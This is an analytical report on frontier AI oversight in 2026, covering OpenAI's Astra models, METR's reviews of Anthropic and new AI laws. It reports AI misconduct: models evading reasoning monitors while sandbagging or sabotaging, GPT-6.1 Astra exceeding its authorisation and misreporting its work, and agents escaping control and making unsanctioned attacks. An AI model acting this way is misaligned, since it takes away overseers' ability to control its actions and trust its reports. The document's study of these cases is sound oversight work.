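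The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be the latest. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the framework as their foundation. In August it promised to revise the framework. On the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under these guidelines, staff should document why the risk is acceptable before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to have them write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

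The missing revision matters because the 2025 framework has the least detail on Critical, the most dangerous level. Its examples of adequate safeguards are all for the High level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but GPT-6 Astra did so before OpenAI published an update. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already complained that even the High safeguards came with no stated level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

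### Rating GPT-6 Astra

After a few days of tests in early August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model, then called Astra. By 1 September it had reached a decision.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can build exploits from known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and in one attack it used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It produced a file that ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened it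 and, separately, a way to give an ordinary user account full control.

Irregular, an outside evaluator, also found a large jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges on a test involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63% of the Easy ones, compared with 14%. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, Elite, so a model can be rated Critical and still fail the hardest ones.

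Read literally, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped part of Astra's training for two weeks, then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, and four days later it announced that the present version was Critical. OpenAI could argue that it complied because in August it only suspected the model was Critical. For a model that might reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, and OpenAI was adding them. That reading is defensible, but OpenAI both wrote the framework and decided when to treat the model as Critical.

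### The safeguards, and what they left open

OpenAI had to stop criminals from using the model to attack others and stop the model from attacking anything on its own initiative, as the company's agents had done in July.

OpenAI tried to prevent criminal use by training Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would get at least one answer 59% of the time. The real figure should be much lower, because separate classifiers check the conversation and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. But refusals alone could hardly have justified a release, and OpenAI also restricted access. It first allowed a small group of testers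 to use Astra for advanced security work, and planned to extend this access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company warned other customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security.

To see whether Astra would misbehave unprompted, OpenAI staff took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. As a further safeguard, OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever a customer's task involves tools, and can stop the task automatically.

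Those monitors had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. The monitors did not catch Astra when testers told it to do badly on purpose, and they sometimes missed it when testers told it to sabotage certain tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that it had seen no hidden messages in innocent-looking text.

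Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, called the loss of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face" in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI replied that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that nobody had intended this. Von Arx's comparison seems too strong for a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone. But the weakness does bear on the rest of the evidence, because a model that can deliberately fail a test without detection might also deliberately pass one, and OpenAI's case for release relied heavily on tests that Astra had passed.

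Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported the evening after the launch that OpenAI had changed several of the model's benchmark results. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it gave Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Dated corrections are welcome, but they make it harder to know which results OpenAI relied on when it decided to release the model.

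### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed inside

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining why the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users what work it had done. Jain's statement doesn't make clear whether the model lied about its work or described it badly. OpenAI does not appear to have published measurements of either fault, so outsiders can't tell how often each occurred, or whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the model already on sale.

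Jain described a trade-off between laziness and disobedience. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a database that it has no permission to edit. A lazy agent gives up, perhaps too early, while a persistent one keeps trying and may use a password it found in somebody's files. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but apparently OpenAI had not managed to make it both persistent and obedient.

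OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which overstepped its instructions. The rating measures ability, and under the framework a dangerous ability determines how strong the safeguards must be but does not rule out release. Most customers never need GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, so OpenAI could restrict them through refusals and a list of approved users. A habit of exceeding instructions is much harder to restrict, because it can appear in any long task, even when the customer has done nothing wrong, and an inaccurate report at the end keeps the customer from noticing.

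The fault was probably also more serious than it sounds. GPT-6.1 belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra and was presumably about as good at hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents had shown what can happen when an AI that is good at hacking ignores the limits of its task. OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection against such behaviour and monitoring as an extra layer, so a failure of alignment removes the main protection.

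Money may have made it easier for OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had been delaying its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, since August. Customers could keep using that model while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, so the second delay cost less. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day, so the publicity was also well timed. Neither the lower cost nor the timing makes Jain's reasons false.

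OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to reconcile with what happened to GPT-6 Astra that week. Also on 28 September, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people later install.) OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet. Both findings can be right, because the tests covered different situations and a simulated attack harms nobody. But the behaviour AISI found in the released model was roughly the behaviour that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, OpenAI added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on that model.

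### GPT-6.2 Astra and the British test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it held back GPT-6.1. It wrote that month that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that it checked during training, as well as before deployment, how well monitors could follow a model's reasoning. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

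The model had also become faster at hacking. On 1 December the British institute AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built to be its hardest test. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it has no deliberate way in. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. AISI gave an agent only a connection to the network, with no login, and the objective of recovering the scrambled password of the research department's chief administrator account.

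AISI spent five months building a hardened cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

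The institute published a long list of caveats. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network while they worked. One of Windows' main protections was off because it did not run well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better start than the institute had intended. But the institute thinks the models can probably do more than it saw. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

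The agents had a general goal and a hardened target, and they invented techniques to achieve the goal. This is close to the wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold, so the test supports the rating OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. OpenAI did not rate the model too low, even though a company judging its own product has a reason to.

The test provides little evidence about the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1, since an agent ordered to break in has few limits to overstep. It also didn't delay the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI published its findings two weeks after customers got the model. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. The company may have known the result before it released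 the model.

### Should the strongest models stay inside the companies?

In November Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's summary, *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, both companies had unreleased models far more capable than any available to the public, and some employees doubted that anyone could control them. One researcher feared that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some staff wanted to stop training new models. Others discussed restricting the strongest ones to internal use, or to a limited group of businesses and researchers.

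Limiting a model to a small group of users has some merit, because a company can vet a few thousand people and watch them closely, which it can't do with a billion. The public would still get some of the benefits. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that an unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of others.

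Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, and that it might slow down or withhold releases even at a commercial cost. In August it described an unreleased model of its own, "Model 2", which was somewhat better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks and which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's staff used both models heavily for coding, agents' work and generating data. A model used this way inside a company may have more access to valuable systems than any customer would give it.

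The accidents of 2026 support Anthropic's position. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes another unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such accidents to a new aircraft crashing on people on the ground during a test flight. Transformer also warns of slower dangers. An employee could remove a model's safeguards and use it for an attack, or a model that writes much of a company's code could secretly corrupt the experiments on its successor.

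Keeping a model inside the company therefore addresses misuse by the public but leaves most of the other risks in place. It may also add a risk, because outsiders lose their best chance to find faults the company missed. The British institute tests models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Releasing a model to vetted outsiders, as in Project Glasswing, keeps some of that scrutiny while limiting misuse. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is less reassuring, since a model that exceeds its authority is a hazard to OpenAI's engineers as well as its customers.

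### Praise for restraint, and its limits

Most of the researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision to hold back GPT-6.1. Fazl Barez of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make these decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that the decision was debated at all, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also said that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

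The comparison with cars hurts OpenAI's case as much as it helps. Brakes have to meet a standard that the carmaker did not write, and an inspector can measure them. An outsider can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar is or whether GPT-6 Astra would have cleared it. OpenAI could have partly answered these questions by publishing both models' results on the same tests.

The one real advantage of letting a company judge its own models is speed. OpenAI's staff saw GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before any outsider could have, and they needed nobody's permission to stop. An outside reviewer with a veto would not remove that power, because a company could still hold back a model the reviewer would allow. The veto would matter for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI wanted to release. The reviewer could have asked OpenAI whether weaker monitoring was acceptable in the first model rated Critical,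 and blocked the release if the answer was poor.

OpenAI does not claim that its own judgement is enough. Six days after GPT-6 Astra's release, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Such rules would certainly cover GPT-6 Astra. They would catch a fault like GPT-6.1's only if they also required evidence that models capable enough to be covered stay within their instructions.

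## Outside reviewers: METR, a panel of cryptographers and the promised auditors

OpenAI judged its own Astra models, but in the autumn of 2026 outsiders examined some other safety claims more closely. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a panel of cryptographers assessed an attack that a Claude model had discovered. Six companies also promised the White House they would hire auditors. METR and the cryptographers could only give opinions, and their reviews depended heavily on what the companies let them see and publish.

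### METR's October review

METR, based in Berkeley, California, has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. Donations fund METR, but the companies also give it free access and tokens (the units in which they meter model use), which it uses for evaluations and its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

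In October it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them act unnoticed. Another is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour. If a model did turn out to be misaligned, Anthropic expected its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in most cases, but it rated this only "somewhat likely" for misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown.

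In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of that report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it but cut nothing, and METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk had been low in July. It believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the company can't rule out hidden misalignment, its case depends on safeguards that it rates "somewhat likely" to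 work and on the models not being capable enough to do serious damage.

That is a good reason to think a model from July was safe, but little reason to think the next one will be, because limits on ability disappear as models improve. An alignment method that works might keep working on more capable models.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn people about this because Anthropic did not use its veto.

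Anthropic does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the October review, but it has said more about why outsiders can't see all the evidence.

### Right answer, weak argument

METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring, after reviewing Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to its small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

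| Published in 2026 | Risk reviewed | Did METR accept the conclusion? | What did it think of the case? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 May | Automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Yes, the risk was very low | Evidence inadequate |
| 20 October | Misalignment, models as of July | Probably, the risk was low | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| 5 November | Automated research, models as of July | Yes, the risk was low | Models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

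In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the company's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. This reasoning is sound for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have used it when deciding whether to release the model, because much of the evidence came from after the release.

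An American ethics committee could have sent back such a weak application, even if its members suspected that nobody would get hurt. METR had to say whether it thought Anthropic's conclusion was true, and the company could accept every criticism of its argument and still carry on.

The reviews led Anthropic to plan revisions to its February report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could compare them. Preparing for review also exposed a mistake. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems. While preparing transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search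 to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### The evidence METR could not publish

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They saw far more than the October reviewers had, including data on training runs, test scores for unreleased models and the company's forecasts, and they interviewed employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff on the project estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They thought AI itself probably accounted for much of the increase.

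They found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more. The finding makes the October review more worrying. METR had thought the models were safe mainly because their abilities were limited, and those abilities were now growing about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers about the removal. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. The October reviewers had seen much less but could publish everything they wrote.

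Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

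The roadmap argument is serious. If METR had explained exactly which methods had doubled Anthropic's speed, a less careful company could have copied them within months. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular cut serves. Another evaluator with the same access could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions without revealing it to competitors.

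### Six evaluators inside the company

On 15 October, five days before the misalignment review came out, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees would get company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may remove information in limited areas only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

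UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes this access as the highest of three levels. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator at the top level, where it can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

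McCandlish stressed that the November assessment was separate from this arrangement. It isn't clear whether the new terms would have let Anthropic make the same cuts. "Information that could accelerate other developers" sounds much broader than details of architecture, so METR may be able to publish more next time.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. Anthropic can't suppress any particular report, but it can end the arrangement. The company compares the evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had attacked this comparison a month earlier, when Dario Amodei first proposed the idea, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, a power banks don't have over their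 inspectors.

Gyges also argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre, Constellation, that hosts some of those employees. Under accountants' stricter rules, an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks that if the same rules applied to METR, it might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic altogether.

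The point about size is hard to dismiss. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Six people splitting those transcripts and spending one minute on each would need almost 13 years of full-time work. Review can still be useful, since auditors of any large organisation rely on samples and on the client's records. But METR will have to depend heavily on AI to read the output of AI, and some of the AI it uses may be Anthropic's own.

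The point about friendships seems weaker, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and most of them have worked with one another. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are also fairly blunt. Gyges's objection to the comparison with banks holds up best, although METR is better placed in one respect, since its reports are public while American bank inspectors' reports are normally confidential.

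### The lattice panel

In cryptography, outsiders can check much more of the evidence themselves. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve the ones that protect most data today, so governments want people to switch to encryption based on new problems. Many of these involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on lattice problems.

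In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results on lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. These results seemed more alarming at first. One paper describes a new attack, and three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

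The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. Such an algorithm can be a theoretical breakthrough and still be too slow to use. For a problem of size n = 1,024, an algorithm whose work grows as n³ takes about a billion steps. If the work doubles each time n grows by one, it takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits. Quasi-polynomial growth lies between these two. For example, an algorithm might need 2 to the power (log₂ n)² steps, which here is 2¹⁰⁰ and would take about 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second. But if someone reduced the exponent on the logarithm from 2 to 1.5, the same problem would take only about three billion steps.

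The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel, assessed the attack's practical implications in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). It found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. The panel almost certainly saw the results in advance, because its assessment dates from November and Anthropic published the papers on the last day of that month.

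On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards. NIST issued those standards and has a reputation to protect, so its statement alone would have been less convincing.

Anyone with enough training can run the proofs through a checker, so nobody has to rely on Anthropic or the panel to know that the theorems are true. The panel judged what the theorems meant for systems in use and how fast the attack might improve. Other cryptographers can read the same papers and disagree with those judgments, but METR's readers can't examine the evidence Anthropic removed.

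### A request to stop

Other discoveries from the same period are still secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that unpublished findings about cryptography now in use were separate from the lattice papers, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Those findings led US officials to urge a faster switch to new encryption, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

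The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

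There is a good case for the request. Users can install a browser patch in minutes, but replacing the encryption in banks, satellites and government archives takes years. A spy who has stored encrypted messages can also read them once a method exists, and no later update will protect those messages. A pause would delay some research and the companies could end it whenever they liked, but nobody can withdraw a published attack.

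The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disagreed. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign team finds the same weakness during an American pause, defenders will have lost time for nothing. Some of the research also helps defenders directly, as three of Anthropic's four lattice papers did.

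Goldwasser is probably right about research, and the government is probably right about publication. The companies could act on both views by continuing to look for weaknesses while telling very few people what they find, and their joint statement comes close to this. It is harder to decide who those people should be. The NSA protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so it may sometimes want a weakness to stay open. A review that also included NIST and a few outside cryptographers would be less affected by that conflict of interest.

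### The accord's auditors

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Despite its name, the accord also concerns ordinary AI. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

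The accord has four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Several signatories already had some of these. OpenAI, for instance, had a Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee. The biggest addition is a regular outside audit, which comes closest to giving the public an assessment independent of the companies' own.

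None of this has legal force. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to set up their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has decided what they should measure. An early auditor could help to write good standards, but a company could also pick one whose methods suit it.

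The promise is also loose about who counts as an auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with external "auditors or evaluators". Besides METR and SecureBio, Anthropic uses Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps its clients adopt AI, including Claude. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, which had been the main victim of OpenAI's escaped agents in July and might be a demanding reviewer.

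### What would make an auditor independent?

Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include expertise and independence, such as not owning shares in the company. Those conditions are sensible, but financial auditing suggests they are not enough. In the Enron scandal of 2001, the auditor was one of the world's most respected accounting firms, but it also earned a great deal from Enron for other work. Congress tightened the rules the following year in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

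| Reviewer | Who pays | What it sees | Who controls publication | Power to delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, October review | Donors | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic, by veto or redaction | None |
| METR, November assessment | Donors | Internal data and interviews | METR, except for any non-public information Anthropic removes | None |
| METR's embedded team | Donors | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | METR, with limited redactions | None |
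| Auditor of a listed US company | The company, through independent directors | The company's accounts and records | The law requires a public opinion | The company cannot file complete annual accounts without an opinion |

METR is more financially independent than an accounting firm, which is paid by the client it audits. American law reduces that problem by having a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hire the auditor, set the fee and supervise the work. The accord's board committees could do the same for AI auditors. If the chief executive chooses the auditor instead, the auditor will have a reason to please the chief executive.

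How an evaluator can be dismissed matters as much as how it is appointed. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it has to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. During METR's assessment in early 2026, by contrast, a company could have withdrawn without a public announcement. An evaluator is much more likely to write a report that embarrasses the company if the company can't quietly replace it. The accord could copy the rule for auditors at almost no cost and without exposing trade secrets.

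Financial auditing also helps answer the companies' case for confidentiality. Auditors see contracts, salaries and unannounced products, then publish a short opinion without most of the underlying evidence. Investors accept this partly because a public board inspects the auditing firms and can punish bad work. No such board inspects AI evaluators. Even if McCandlish is right about every redaction, the public would have more reason to trust METR's conclusions if someone with the authority to see the evidence sometimes checked them.

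The comparison has limits because an AI evaluator has to predict what a new kind of system will do, while an auditor checks whether accounts give a fair picture of the past year under rules that accountants have refined for generations. METR's staff disagreed even about how fast Anthropic was progressing. An evaluator with an absolute veto would block some good models by mistake, so a power to delay would be easier to defend. The board committee could agree not to approve a release until it had received the auditor's opinion and answered it in writing. METR published its October review three months after the July date to which Anthropic's claim applied. Under such a rule, Anthropic's directors would have had to explain, before customers got the next model, why they were content with a case that was "far from adequate".

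## What the law requires before a test or release, and what it leaves out

As of December 2026, no American statute requires an AI company to get outside approval before it tests or releases a frontier model. In June, officials had to adapt export controls to take two models offline. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws for the most capable models, but these mainly require developers to describe the models' risks in advance and report serious accidents.

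### Three laws

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. New York's RAISE Act, whose amended text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same threshold as California. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would take almost four months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

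| | EU AI Act | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Model duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk | Anyone who trains a model above the threshold, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | As in California |
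| Before release | Test the model and reduce its risks; signatories of the code of practice also send officials a safety report | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model no later than its release | As in California, plus a disclosure statement |
| Power to refuse a release | None, but the European Commission can later restrict or recall a model | None | None |
| Internal deployment | Disputed | The framework must cover it; the state gets a summary of any risk assessments, normally every three months | As in California |
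| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cyber breach under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The European fine is large enough to matter, since a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. California's maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. Both states' penalty clauses for these duties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report a serious incident, but it faces no such fine if it doesn't.

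In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring and credit decisions, until December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But it kept the duties for AI models on their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes, and the Commission's AI Office received its enforcement powers on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

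Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable", a judgment they make themselves. They send their safety report to the AI Office before launch but don't have to wait for an answer.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

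Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, and reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. A staff analysis for the California Legislature says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for any of this.

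The company must then follow the framework it wrote, and California's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. Until 2026, nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could readily enforce the promises in their safety policies. But the rule gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A company can also revise its framework at any time, even to loosen it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026.

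SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company is endangering the public or breaking this law. That gives some employees the outside channel that Jacob Hilton and his colleagues asked for in 2024.

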